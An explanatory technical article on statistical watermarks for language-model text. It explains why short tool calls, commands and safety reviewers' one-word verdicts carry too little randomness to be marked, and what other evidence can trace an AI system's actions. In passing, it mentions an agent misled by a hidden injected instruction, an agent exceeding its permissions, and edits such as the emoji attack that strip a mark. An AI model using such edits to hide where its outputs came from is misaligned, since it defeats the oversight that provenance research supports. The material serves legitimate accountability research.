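# Which safety-relevant AI outputs cannot carry a statistical watermark, and what can establish their origin instead

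## How a statistical watermark uses a model's free choices

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in text written by a language model. The company that runs the model creates the pattern by using a secret key to make small choices between words that would serve equally well. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a program with the same key, called a detector, can test a passage for it and estimate how likely it is that the model had a part in writing it. Researchers proposed the technique in 2022 and 2023 to make it harder to pass off machine-written essays, propaganda and fake news as human work. The law has since become the main reason to use it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, as OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* explains, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all added text watermarks to their products.

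Language models also run commands, send payments, and approve or refuse requests. After an accident or attack, an investigator may need to know whether an AI system was behind a particular action. Because of how models produce text, a watermark can help only where the model had real alternatives, and a command or one-word verdict offers few.

### One token at a time

A language model works in tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 of them or more, according to Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step the model takes in the text so far and computes a score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If token k has logit l_k, its probability is

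p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

The software that serves the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and begins the next step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token instead of drawing at random.

A watermark acts on the random draw, so it needs steps at which more than one token has a real chance of being chosen. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares two prompts. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which, while "2 + 2 =" has only one good answer.

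Entropy puts a number on this freedom. For a draw with probabilities p_k it is

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

and the unit is the bit. Suppose that a model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of one half each. The entropy of that step is one bit, the same as a coin toss. Suppose that after "2 + 2 =" it gives "4" a probability of 99.9% and one other token the remaining 0.1%. The entropy is then about 0.011 bits, and nearly ninety such steps contain as much freedom as a single coin toss. Over a longer output the bits add up: ten coin tosses make ten bits, which correspond to 1,024 equally likely outputs.

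Sums are one example of such outputs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two others, the sentence about the quick brown fox and a one-line loop that adds up the entries of an array. In both, the first few tokens almost completely determine the rest. A person and a machine would therefore write the same thing, so the text cannot be used to tell them apart. A watermark would also have to force in an unexpected token to leave a trace, which would probably break the loop.

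The freedom a prompt leaves also depends on the model. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings can narrow the distribution further. The same prompt may therefore leave a newer model less freedom than its predecessor.

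### The list method

Before each new token, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The software feeds the previous token into a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed but random-looking number, and uses that number to seed the random number generator that makes the split. In the strictest version of the method, the software draws the next token only from the green list. A detector with the hash function and the generator can rebuild every list from the text and count the green tokens, without needing the model or the prompt. Someone who writes without knowing the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing T tokens without a red one is 1 in 2^T.

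The strict rule does badly on low-entropy text. In many collections of text, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the strict rule may forbid it. The researchers therefore prefer a soft rule, which adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax step and leaves the red tokens available. With δ = 2, this multiplies a green token's probability relative to a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If a red token has a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative is green, the green token's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The soft rule therefore has almost no effect where there is one right answer, which protects the text but leaves little for the detector to find.

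To decide whether a count of green tokens is suspiciously high, the detector computes a z-score, the distance between the count and its expected value in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens in the passage and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. If T = 200 and γ = ½, unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, or about 128 green tokens in this case, and about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages should cross it. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open model, continue news-like texts with δ = 2. The marked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of them crossed the threshold.

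The detector's misses were all in the quarter of passages with the lowest entropy, and it caught all of the other 375. In one published miss, the model reproduced almost word for word a local sports report it had evidently memorised, and the output scored −1.13, below what chance would give. Another miss, a hockey report with a long string of dates and times in a fixed template, scored only 2.40.

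A human text could also set off the detector if it often enough repeats a pair of tokens that happens to score green. The lists depend on the preceding token, so the pair scores green every time it recurs. The researchers' main remedy is to count each repeated sequence only once. This leaves the detector with far fewer tokens to count in formats that repeat themselves by design, such as a data file whose records all use the same field names.

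### Keyed randomness

An older idea leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the source of the random numbers used to sample tokens from them. Aaronson outlined it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, while he was on leave at OpenAI. The random numbers come from a pseudorandom function, which combines the secret key with the last few tokens and returns numbers that look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi. The game feels no different, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the moves can later work out where they came from.

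In the version that Aaronson developed, which he calls the Gumbel Softmax Scheme in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the pseudorandom function gives every candidate token i a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i)

where p_i is the model's probability for that token. The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens by exactly the right amount, so that over all possible keys token i still wins with probability p_i. To test a text, the detector recomputes the keyed number of each token that appears in it. In unmarked text these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they lean towards 1, as *MirrorMark* (2026), a later proposal in the same line, sets out.

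How far the chosen tokens' keyed numbers rise above the average for unmarked text, 0.5, depends on how much choice the model had. A chosen token with probability p has an average keyed number of 1/(1 + p). This is 0.67 for a token with a probability of 50%, but 0.50025 for one with a probability of 99.9%, and no realistic number of tokens like the second would add up to evidence. Aaronson reported that his prototype got a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens of ordinary text. He also had a mathematical bound on the number needed, which depends on the text's average entropy.

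Researchers call a mark of this kind distribution-preserving, or non-distortionary, because the probabilities stay the same on average over keys. Xiang Li, first author of the paper on textGrain, OpenAI's text watermark, gave a simple example in an interview with 樊晓丽 (Fan Xiaoli, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. In it, a model is equally likely to write that the weather is "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but any single key shifts the probability, and the detector looks for that shift. Aaronson's rule is the extreme case, since a given key and context leave only one possible word.

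SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, keeps some of the chance by running a knockout tournament. Their example has three rounds:

1. The software hashes the key together with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. From the seed, three keyed functions each give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's own distribution, in which the same token may turn up several times, and pairs them at random.
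4. In each pair the candidate with the higher score under the first function goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final. The winner becomes the next token.

The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text over all the functions. Unmarked text should average about one half, and marked text somewhat more. The gain again depends on the model's uncertainty. When two tokens are equally likely, a single round between two candidates raises the winner's expected score from 0.5 to 0.625. When one token has a probability of 99.9%, both candidates are nearly always that token, and the expected score is only 0.5005. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which extracts more evidence from each token, but each round uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less.

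In Google DeepMind's tests, text marked with SynthID-Text was easier to detect than text of the same length marked with Aaronson's rule, and the advantage was greatest at low entropy. The company also compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. The shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02%, which was within the range of chance. Google then put the watermark into production.

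The companies have since settled on keyed-randomness methods. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models, and according to Li, OpenAI's textGrain also preserves the model's probabilities on average over keys. The list method had more influence on researchers who wanted something easy to analyse, and many experiments on code and agents still build on it. But its soft rule changes the model's probabilities, which a company would rather avoid in its product.

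### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

Two numbers describe how well a detector works: the false positive rate, which is the chance that it flags unmarked text, and detection power, which is the chance that it flags marked text. Raising the threshold lowers both. With a weaker nudge of δ = 1, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 76.7% of marked passages at a threshold of z = 4 and 50.4% at z = 5. A detection figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at which the researchers measured it.

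As is usual, OpenAI's textGrain watermark was easier to detect in longer passages and where the wording was more flexible. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones. OpenAI described the rates as substantially lower for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

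Whether a 1% false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare marked text is among the documents being searched. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a rate of 0.1%, in which 1,000 of a million documents carry a mark. A detector with 90% power finds 900 of them but also flags 999 unmarked documents, so fewer than half of its flags are correct. An investigator who runs a detector over a company's entire record of commands, looking for a handful that an AI system issued, would get at least as high a share of false alarms.

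The need for a known error rate also affects which test to use. Dathathri and colleagues propose, among other scoring methods, a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which compares its own watermark with SynthID-Text, uses a z-score instead. A trained detector depends on the texts it learned from, and in a legal setting a false positive can amount to a wrongful accusation.

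### Agents, tool calls and safety-relevant outputs

An agent is a language model that acts through software and takes several steps towards a goal. The model itself still only produces tokens. When it is to do something, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a program and supplies the details the program needs. The harness, the software that runs the agent, reads the request, carries it out and passes the result back to the model. Many tool calls use JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. An agent with instructions to pay invoice 88 might write:

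```json
{"tool": "send_payment",
 "arguments": {"to": "NL-4471", "amount": 250.00,
               "currency": "EUR", "note": "Invoice 88"}}
```

The model could freely choose hardly any of these tokens. The format determines the brackets, quotation marks and field names, and a harness would normally reject a call that misspelled the tool's name. The invoice determines the recipient, amount and currency. Only the note could vary, since the model could just as well have written "Payment for invoice 88" or "Inv. 88". A choice among four equally likely wordings would supply two bits. Even if the key fully determined the wording, one in four unmarked payments would match it by chance.

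A verdict leaves even less room for a watermark. Companies use language models as reviewers that read another system's proposed action and answer "safe" or "unsafe". A choice between two answers has at most one bit of entropy, which it reaches only when the reviewer considers both equally likely. At 99% certainty, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. Strengthening the watermark would not solve this, because it would interfere with the reviewer's judgement. Suppose a reviewer gives "unsafe" a 10% probability and "safe" 90%, and the list method with δ = 2 puts only "unsafe" on the green list. The probability of an "unsafe" verdict rises to 45% because of the watermark, not because of anything in the action under review.

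An output counts as safety-relevant here if it changes something outside the text, such as a command, a payment, a grant of access or code that goes into a live program, or if it decides whether something is allowed, such as a reviewer's verdict. This definition depends on an output's consequences, not its entropy, so some safety-relevant outputs still have plenty of room for a watermark. A long email that an agent sends to a customer is one example. But the outputs with the most direct effects tend to be short and exact, because another program has to act on them.

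Keeping a copy of everything a model writes does not fully solve the problem either. Aaronson considered this alternative in his lecture and saw a privacy problem, since searching the database might reveal how other people had used the model. He also saw that a match may not show where a text came from. The model may well have listed the first hundred prime numbers at some point, but so may anyone else. The same is true of a routine command to delete a temporary folder. A match shows that the model once wrote the command, but an investigator needs to know who issued it on a certain machine at a certain time.

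### Four questions about an action

Suppose someone disputes the payment above. People may ask whether an AI was involved, which model or agent acted, whether anyone had authorised the payment, and whether it did harm. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

A watermark is most useful for showing whether an AI was involved, but even that evidence is limited. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a detected mark means that Claude may have processed the content, perhaps only to translate or proofread a person's writing. A missing mark proves nothing, because the passage may be too short, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from a model without a watermark. Few outsiders can run the test, because the laboratories tightly control their detectors and keys, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You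 Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

A watermark can sometimes help show which model or agent acted. Each provider has its own key, so a mark can point to one company's models. Anthropic's mark carries nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Phan and colleagues describe designs that use many keys or a hidden message to tie a text to a particular user or session. These designs need more elaborate decoding, and unmarked text is more likely to match a key when the detector accepts more of them. When one agent copies a marked paragraph from another and sends it on, the mark identifies the model that wrote it, though the sending agent may run on a different model.

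Authorisation depends on permissions, which lie outside the text. The JSON call for a payment that the account holder approved can be identical to one that an agent made after a stranger's hidden instruction misled it, so no pattern in the wording could distinguish them. An investigator would need to see who gave the agent access to the account, for what purpose and up to what amount.

Whether an action causes harm is a separate question from whether it was authorized and which agent took it. The account holder may have approved a payment, and everyone may agree which agent made it, but the money may still have gone to a fraudster who forged the invoice. Conversely, an agent that exceeds its permissions to read a harmless file has broken a rule without hurting anyone. To judge harm, someone has to look at what the action did, or at what it is about to do if there is to be any chance of stopping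 it.

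## The theory of how much randomness a detectable mark needs

A detector can catch a watermark in a given output only up to a certain rate, which depends on how many false positives people will accept and on how the model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. This limit follows from the definition of a false positive, so it applies to the list method, keyed randomness and any future method.

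### The basic limit

*Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derived the limit by treating detection as a statistical test. *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that covers every detector and every way of sharing the secret randomness. In the proof, y is a whole output, such as a command or a verdict, and α is the false positive rate.

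1. Let Q(y) be the probability that the marked model writes y, averaged over all secret keys.
2. With some keys the detector flags y, and with others it does not. If a person who knows nothing of the key types y, the chance of a false alarm is the share of keys that flag y. This share can therefore be at most α.
3. The detector catches a marked y only if the model writes y and the key is one that flags y. Two things cannot happen together more often than either happens alone, so the probability of this is at most Q(y) and also at most α.
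4. Adding up all possible outputs gives

detection power ≤ Σ_y min(Q(y), α)

A well-designed watermark can make the two events in step 3 coincide as often as possible, but it cannot make the second event more frequent.

A watermark can in principle reach this limit. In an example from He and colleagues, a model writes a, b or c with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the detector has a false positive rate of 1/4. The key supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The software writes a if the number is below 1/4, b if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and c if it is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the number is above 2/3, the software writes a or b, in proportions that restore the model's original probabilities. The detector uses the same number and flags an output only if the number lies in that output's interval, so it flags nothing above 2/3. It catches two thirds of marked outputs, which is the limit.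 If it also flagged the remaining third, it would too often flag an a or b that a person wrote.

The result requires the false positive rate α to hold for every fixed text, however common that text is. If α only had to hold on average, a detector could wrongly flag up to 0.1% of unmarked texts, for example. When one-word verdicts made up less than 0.1% of unmarked texts, the detector could flag all of them and stay within the limit. It would catch every marked verdict, but an investigator could not use it to tell marked verdicts from unmarked ones. He and colleagues choose the stricter requirement because human writing can take any form and nobody knows its distribution.

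The rate is also a probability over keys. Once a company has chosen its key, a deterministic detector given only the word "unsafe" will either always flag it or never flag it. A rate of 0.1% means that the detector would always flag the word under one key in a thousand.

### The numbers for short outputs

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, no single output can add more than 0.1% to detection power.

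| Possible outputs | Entropy | Highest possible detection power |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed output | 0 bits | 0.1% |
| Two verdicts, 50% each | 1 bit | 0.2% |
| A call with four forms (97%, 1%, 1%, 1%) | 0.24 bits | 0.4% |
| 500 equally likely outputs | 9 bits | 50% |
| 1,000 equally likely outputs | 10 bits | 100% |

Even when a reviewer is equally likely to answer "safe" or "unsafe", the best possible detector misses 998 of 1,000 marked verdicts. It does little better on a call with four possible forms. The detector is certain to catch a marked output only if no output has a probability above α, which takes at least 1,000 equally likely outputs, or about ten bits. An investigator who searches millions of commands may want a false positive rate of one in a million. Certain detection would then take a million equally likely outputs, or about twenty bits.

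Entropy in the usual sense is only a rough guide to the limit because it is an average. The call with four forms has less entropy than the fifty-fifty verdict but a higher limit. Or suppose a model answers "OK" 99% of the time and otherwise writes a page of free text with 1,000 bits of entropy. Its average entropy is about ten bits, but the detector can detect at most 1.1% of its outputs because the randomness is all in the rare pages. The ten-bit rule is safe only if even the most likely output is rare enough.

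Some other measures of entropy, such as Rényi-2 entropy, give more weight to likely outputs. Rényi-2 entropy depends on how often two independent draws match. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) estimates that ordinary entropy is about 1.6 times Rényi-2 entropy for natural language. The ratio is 2.8 for the four-form call, so compared with Rényi-2 entropy, ordinary entropy overstates the randomness of short, predictable outputs more than that of prose.

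### How small choices add up

The limit on detection power applies to the output as a whole, so small choices can add up. A single choice between two equally likely words allows a detection power of at most 0.2%. Ten independent choices of this kind produce 1,024 equally likely texts, each with a probability just under 0.1%, and the limit rises to 100%.

The choices have to be independent, since a second choice that follows from the first adds no randomness. They also have to be fairly even. If each of the ten is a 90–10 choice, the model has a 35% chance of picking the likelier word every time, and detection power cannot exceed 13%.

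Length can make up for very uneven odds. If each record in a data file leaves the model as little freedom as the four-form call, with one form at 97% and three at 1% each, and the records are independent, the limit is 0.4% for one record, 47% for 41 records and 95% for 100. A long program or data file may therefore be able to carry a mark even though each line is nearly predictable, while a single command of the same kind cannot. The same calculation applies to the choices an agent makes over a whole session. Kirchenbauer and colleagues say that with their list method, a predictable stretch does not prevent detection if the passage around it has enough entropy.

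To reach the limit, a detector generally needs the model's probabilities, and hence the prompt. Most detectors have only the key and the text. Huang and colleagues calculate how much this missing information can matter. In their analysis, the key selects a random share α of all possible texts, and the software steers the model into that share where it can. If the model has 1,000 equally likely outputs and α is 0.1%, about 37% of keys select none of them, and the detector may miss that percentage of marked outputs. With 4,096 equally likely outputs, or 12 bits, the figure falls below 2%. Detection without the model's probabilities therefore requires about two extra bits in this case.

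He and colleagues found that a fixed detector can avoid even this loss if the provider tailors the distribution of the shared random numbers to the model's probabilities. Existing watermarks typically draw these numbers from the same uniform distribution every time. He and colleagues leave an efficient token-by-token version of the ideal scheme largely to future work.

### What distortion buys

A watermark can exceed the limit for the original model only by changing what the model writes. The usual measure of this change is total variation distance, the share of probability that the mark moves from some outputs to others. If the distance is ε, the mark changes at least that share of the outputs, and Huang and colleagues show that detection power rises by at most ε.

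Changing the probabilities of a model's outputs may not improve detection at all. In the analysis by He and colleagues, moving probability helps only if it goes from outputs above α to outputs below α. If α is 0.1%, a reviewer that must answer "safe" or "unsafe", and gives each at least a 0.1% chance, has no outputs below α. However far a watermark pushes its verdicts towards one word or the other, the detector still catches at most 0.2% of them. The list method would therefore distort the reviewer's verdicts without achieving better detection than is possible in theory with a mark that left them alone.

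Most of the unlikely alternatives to the four-form call are wrong. To raise the limit from 0.4% to 50.4%, the mark would have to change half of all calls and spread the replacements over at least 500 forms that the model would hardly ever have written. The five-hundredth-best wording of a sentence in an essay may still be good, but a tool call is usually improbable because it names the wrong recipient, gives the wrong amount or points to a file that does not exist. Code has the same problem, because an unexpected variable name in the middle of a loop is more likely to be a bug than a matter of style.

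A watermark can distort an output without making it less correct when several forms of the output are equivalent. Most programs that read JSON ignore the order of the fields, so the four arguments of the payment call could appear in any of 24 orders. If the watermark made all 24 equally likely, the limit would rise to 2.4%. Also allowing four equally good wordings for the note would raise it to 9.6%, but the detector would still miss nine in ten marked payments.

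### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, each prompt has one possible output, with probability 1. The sum in the limit then has one term, min(1, α), so detection power equals the false positive rate α, and a detector would flag marked outputs as often as unmarked ones.

At temperature zero, the model picks its most likely token with 100% probability. A distribution-preserving watermark has to leave that probability unchanged, so the key has no influence on the text. A developer who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable tool calls therefore also switches off any watermark of this kind. Longer outputs do not help, because none of the steps involves a random draw.

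The list method can work at temperature zero because it changes the logits before the software picks a token. With δ = 2, the software picks the second most likely token, if green, over a red first choice when the green token has more than about 14% of the red token's probability. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested beam search, which compares several possible continuations and needs no random draw. Their detector caught 99.6% of the marked passages, against 98.4% with random sampling.

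Huang and colleagues compared their own scheme with published results from a benchmark called MarkMyWords. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, and the false positive rate was below 2%. The figures are the average number of tokens needed to detect the mark:

| Temperature | List method | Aaronson's rule | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | impossible | impossible |
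| 0.3 | 63 | 890 | 60.5 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 190 | 24 |
| 1 | 136 | 93 | 15 |

Aaronson's rule needs almost ten times as many tokens at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1. The list method needs fewer, but it distorts the text. The last column shows how little text an ideal mark might need. But the comparison favours Huang and colleagues, because their detector has access to the model and the prompt and isn't designed to handle edits.

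### Spike entropy

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted to predict how many green tokens their soft rule would produce in a given text. Ordinary entropy did not suit the purpose, so they defined spike entropy, which is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability:

S(p, m) = Σ_k p_k / (1 + m·p_k)

The constant m depends on the watermark's settings. It is about 0.76 when the green list is half the vocabulary and δ = 2. Spike entropy then ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when the probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. If spike entropy averages S over a text of T tokens, the expected number of green tokens is at least 0.88 × T × S.

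Fully predictable text has a spike entropy of 0.57, so the formula guarantees a green share of only 0.88 × 0.57, or about one half, the same as in unmarked text. The news-like texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiment had an average spike entropy of 0.807. For 200 tokens, the formula then guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens, and the measured average was 159.5.

The soft rule's arithmetic also shows how quickly the necessary length grows as text becomes more predictable. Suppose that every step offers just two tokens, and that the detector needs an average z-score of 4:

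| Odds at each step | Average share of green tokens | Tokens needed | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 69% | 110 | 110 bits |
| 90–10 | 61% | 340 | 160 bits |
| 99.9–0.1 | 50.2% | 1.2 million | 14,000 bits |

At this threshold's false positive rate, the basic limit requires only about 15 bits of entropy. The list method needs seven times as much when the choices are even, and almost a thousand times as much when the next token is nearly certain at every step. Total entropy determines whether a mark is possible at all, but a practical detector also needs reasonably large amounts of entropy at individual steps, because a faint signal gets lost in the random variation of the green count.

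Huang and colleagues found the same gap in general terms. If h is the average entropy per token, earlier methods need a number of tokens that grows as 1/h², while the best possible method needs a number that grows as (1/h) × log(1/h). Halving the entropy per token therefore quadruples the length that earlier methods need and slightly more than doubles it for an ideal one. Better methods could work on shorter passages of code and other predictable text, which is the aim of newer designs such as HeavyWater and SimplexWater. Even an ideal method could not make a detectable mark in a one-word verdict, because the verdict has too little entropy.

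### Undetectable watermarks

A distribution-preserving mark matches the model's output distribution only on average over keys, and a company may use the same key for a long time. If it does, someone who sends the same prompt thousands of times could notice that the answers repeat under Aaronson's rule.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, set a higher standard. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts of their own choice. Their method encodes the text as zeros and ones and works in two stages:

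1. The software writes the beginning of the response with ordinary random numbers. Meanwhile it keeps track of the beginning's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the text actually written.
2. Once the empirical entropy is high enough, the software feeds the beginning and the secret key into a pseudorandom function, which supplies the random numbers for the rest. A beginning that improbable practically never recurs, so the same numbers do not come up twice.

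A short command ends before the first stage does, so it carries no mark and is exactly what the original model would have written. Christ and colleagues prove that every undetectable scheme must leave outputs with low empirical entropy unmarked, because such outputs appear so often that an observer would notice any change in their frequency.

Empirical entropy is calculated for a single output, while ordinary entropy averages over everything the model might have written. For the model that usually answers "OK", that answer has an empirical entropy of 0.01 bits and stays unmarked, but one of its rare pages has around 1,000 bits and might carry a mark.

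The empirical entropy needed for guaranteed detection grows in proportion to λ√L, where λ is the length of the secret key in bits and L is the length of the encoded text. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the constant as 8/ln 2, or about 11.5. With a 128-bit key, a text of a million binary digits would need about 1.5 million bits of entropy, more than such a text normally contains. The requirement is this high because the proof is for near-certain detection, and weaker evidence takes far less text. In the MarkMyWords comparison, this scheme needed 386 tokens at a temperature of 1, but at 0.7 the detector failed on more than half of the texts.

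The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The scheme tolerates cropping but few edits, because the detector needs an unedited stretch of text with enough empirical entropy. In the emoji attack, a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which leaves no such stretch.

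### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, made undetectable watermarks more robust by using error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. Their codes are also pseudorandom, meaning that the encoded messages, called codewords, look like random bits to anyone without the decoding key.

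For each response, the software generates a new codeword and uses it in place of the model's random numbers. If the model writes in zeros and ones, each bit it writes tends to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of a codeword and tries to decode it.

Some errors enter the codeword before anyone edits the text. The software can follow the codeword without changing the model's probabilities when zero and one are equally likely. But if the model is 99.9% certain of a one, it will almost always write a one whatever the codeword contains, and about half of such bits won't match the codeword. Low entropy therefore affects the detector in the same way as an attacker's edits, and the code must be able to correct the errors from both.

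Christ and Gunn's watermark survives cropping, random substitutions of any fixed share of the text below half, and random deletions of any fixed share short of the whole text. Its security depends mainly on a strong form of the learning parity with noise assumption, which is roughly that no one can efficiently solve a large system of equations in zeros and ones when some of the answers are wrong. The result on deletions also requires the text to be varied enough for the errors to look random.

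These guarantees concern bits, and a person who replaces one word can change many bits at once, because each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits to encode. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that direct encoding also raises the entropy requirement, because a constant fraction of the tokens would need an amount of entropy that grows with the length of the encoding. Many tokens in ordinary language have much less.

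### One bit per token

Mazor and colleagues reduced the requirement to a single bit. For each block of text, a secret function randomly assigns a zero or a one to every token in the vocabulary. At each step, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. If both have the same bit, it picks one at random. If the bits differ, it picks the candidate whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword. This resembles one round of SynthID-Text's tournament and likewise leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average.

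Suppose a token has a probability of at most 50%, and therefore at least one bit of empirical entropy. The two candidates are different tokens at least half the time, and different tokens have different bits half the time. The software can therefore choose the bit in at least a quarter of cases, and in the rest the bit matches the codeword half the time. On average, at least 62.5% of such tokens match the codeword, compared with 50% in unmarked text. For a token with a probability of 99.9%, the figure is 50.05%.

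The theorem requires only a constant fraction of the tokens to have one bit each, over a stretch of output at least n blocks of the code long. The fraction can be small, but it must not shrink as the text gets longer. Here n is the security parameter, a number that grows with the level of security required.

When only a small fraction of tokens have entropy, each block must be very long. If one token in ten has a bit of entropy and an attacker replaces 40% of the tokens at random, Mazor and colleagues' proof requires a code that still works when 49.94% of its bits are wrong. Such a code relies on a very slight regularity across a great many tokens. The result is therefore useful for long documents and perhaps for large programs, but a tool call with one or two free words is far too short.

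The edits that the mark survives depend on what one is willing to assume:

- **Random substitutions:** The mark survives if an attacker replaces just under half of the tokens at random, even if the attacker has decided in advance which synonyms to use. The security assumption is the same as Christ and Gunn's.
- **Random deletions:** The mark also survives the loss of any fixed share of tokens below the whole, but only for "natural" prompts, where errors strike every token independently and with the same probability.
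- **Deliberate edits:** The mark survives a small share of edits that an attacker chooses after reading the text. This needs a newer and less established assumption about codes, and one-bit tokens must make up a constant fraction of the whole output. If that fraction is one in ten, the tolerable share of edits is on the order of one in 10,000.

Better codes could improve some of these figures, but only up to a limit. Mazor and colleagues imagine a model that writes a long sequence of words, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing up to half of the words, an attacker can turn the sequence into any of at least half of all possible sequences. If the attacker can't remove the mark this way, the detector must flag all of those sequences, and therefore at least half of all random ones.

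Huang and colleagues extend the basic limit to edited text in general. Outputs that an editor can turn into the same text can together contribute at most α to detection power. With tool calls, the editor may be the harness itself. If it logs the payment call's arguments in a standard order, all 24 orders become one text and together contribute at most 0.1% to detection power, the same limit as for a call with no free choices.

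## Experiments on marking code and structured data

Researchers usually test watermarks for predictable text on program code, because its rules leave few choices and they can run a marked program to see whether it still works. Most experiments use HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Each problem comes with tests, and the pass rate is the share of generated programs that pass all of their problem's tests.

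Most of these experiments report detection power at a false positive rate just under 5%, which is high for an investigator searching a large collection that contains few marked programs.

### Why the list method breaks programs

*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. After "return", the model's most likely next token was "sum", which was correct. The list method happened to put "sum" on the red list and "mean" on the green list. The software drew "mean", and the program failed.

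A weaker bias would have left "sum" in place, but the detector would have found a red token. Over a whole program, a stronger mark produces more of the green tokens that detection needs, but it also causes more errors. Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off with StarCoder, an open model for writing code. They adjusted the list method until its AUROC reached at least 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random marked program higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At that strength, the pass rate fell from 33.4% to 25.3% on HumanEval, from 37.8% to 24.2% on MBPP, and from 26.3% to 8.6% on DS-1000, a set of data science problems.

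Predictable tokens can also cause false positives on human code. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly every programmer writes "np" after "import numpy as". If many such idioms happen to be green under the company's key, ordinary human programs score too high.

Keyed randomness avoids the broken programs, but the watermark is hard to detect. Lee and colleagues tested a distribution-preserving method by Kuditipudi and colleagues at a temperature of 0.2, a common setting for code. The pass rate on HumanEval stayed at about 33%, but the detector caught only 8.5% of marked programs, compared with almost 5% for guessing. At a temperature of 1, it caught 42.7%, but the pass rate fell to 19.3%. The higher temperature caused that drop, since unmarked programs did no better.

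### Marking only the uncertain tokens

Lee and colleagues' own method, SWEET, applies the list method only where the model is uncertain:

1. Before each token, the software calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.
2. If the entropy is at or below a fixed threshold, the software draws the token as usual.
3. If the entropy is above the threshold, the software applies the list method.
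4. The detector runs the finished program through the model again to recalculate the entropies. It then counts green tokens only where the entropy is above the threshold.

Step 2 protects the program, and step 4 makes the watermark easier to detect. Suppose a program has 60 tokens, of which 40 are certain and 20 are even choices between two tokens. With δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, about 69% of those 20 will be green, or 13.8 instead of the 10 expected by chance. This surplus of 3.8 gives a z-score of about 1.0 if the detector counts all 60 tokens, and 1.7 if it counts only the 20, because the other 40 no longer add random variation. Both scores are far below the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used for news-like text.

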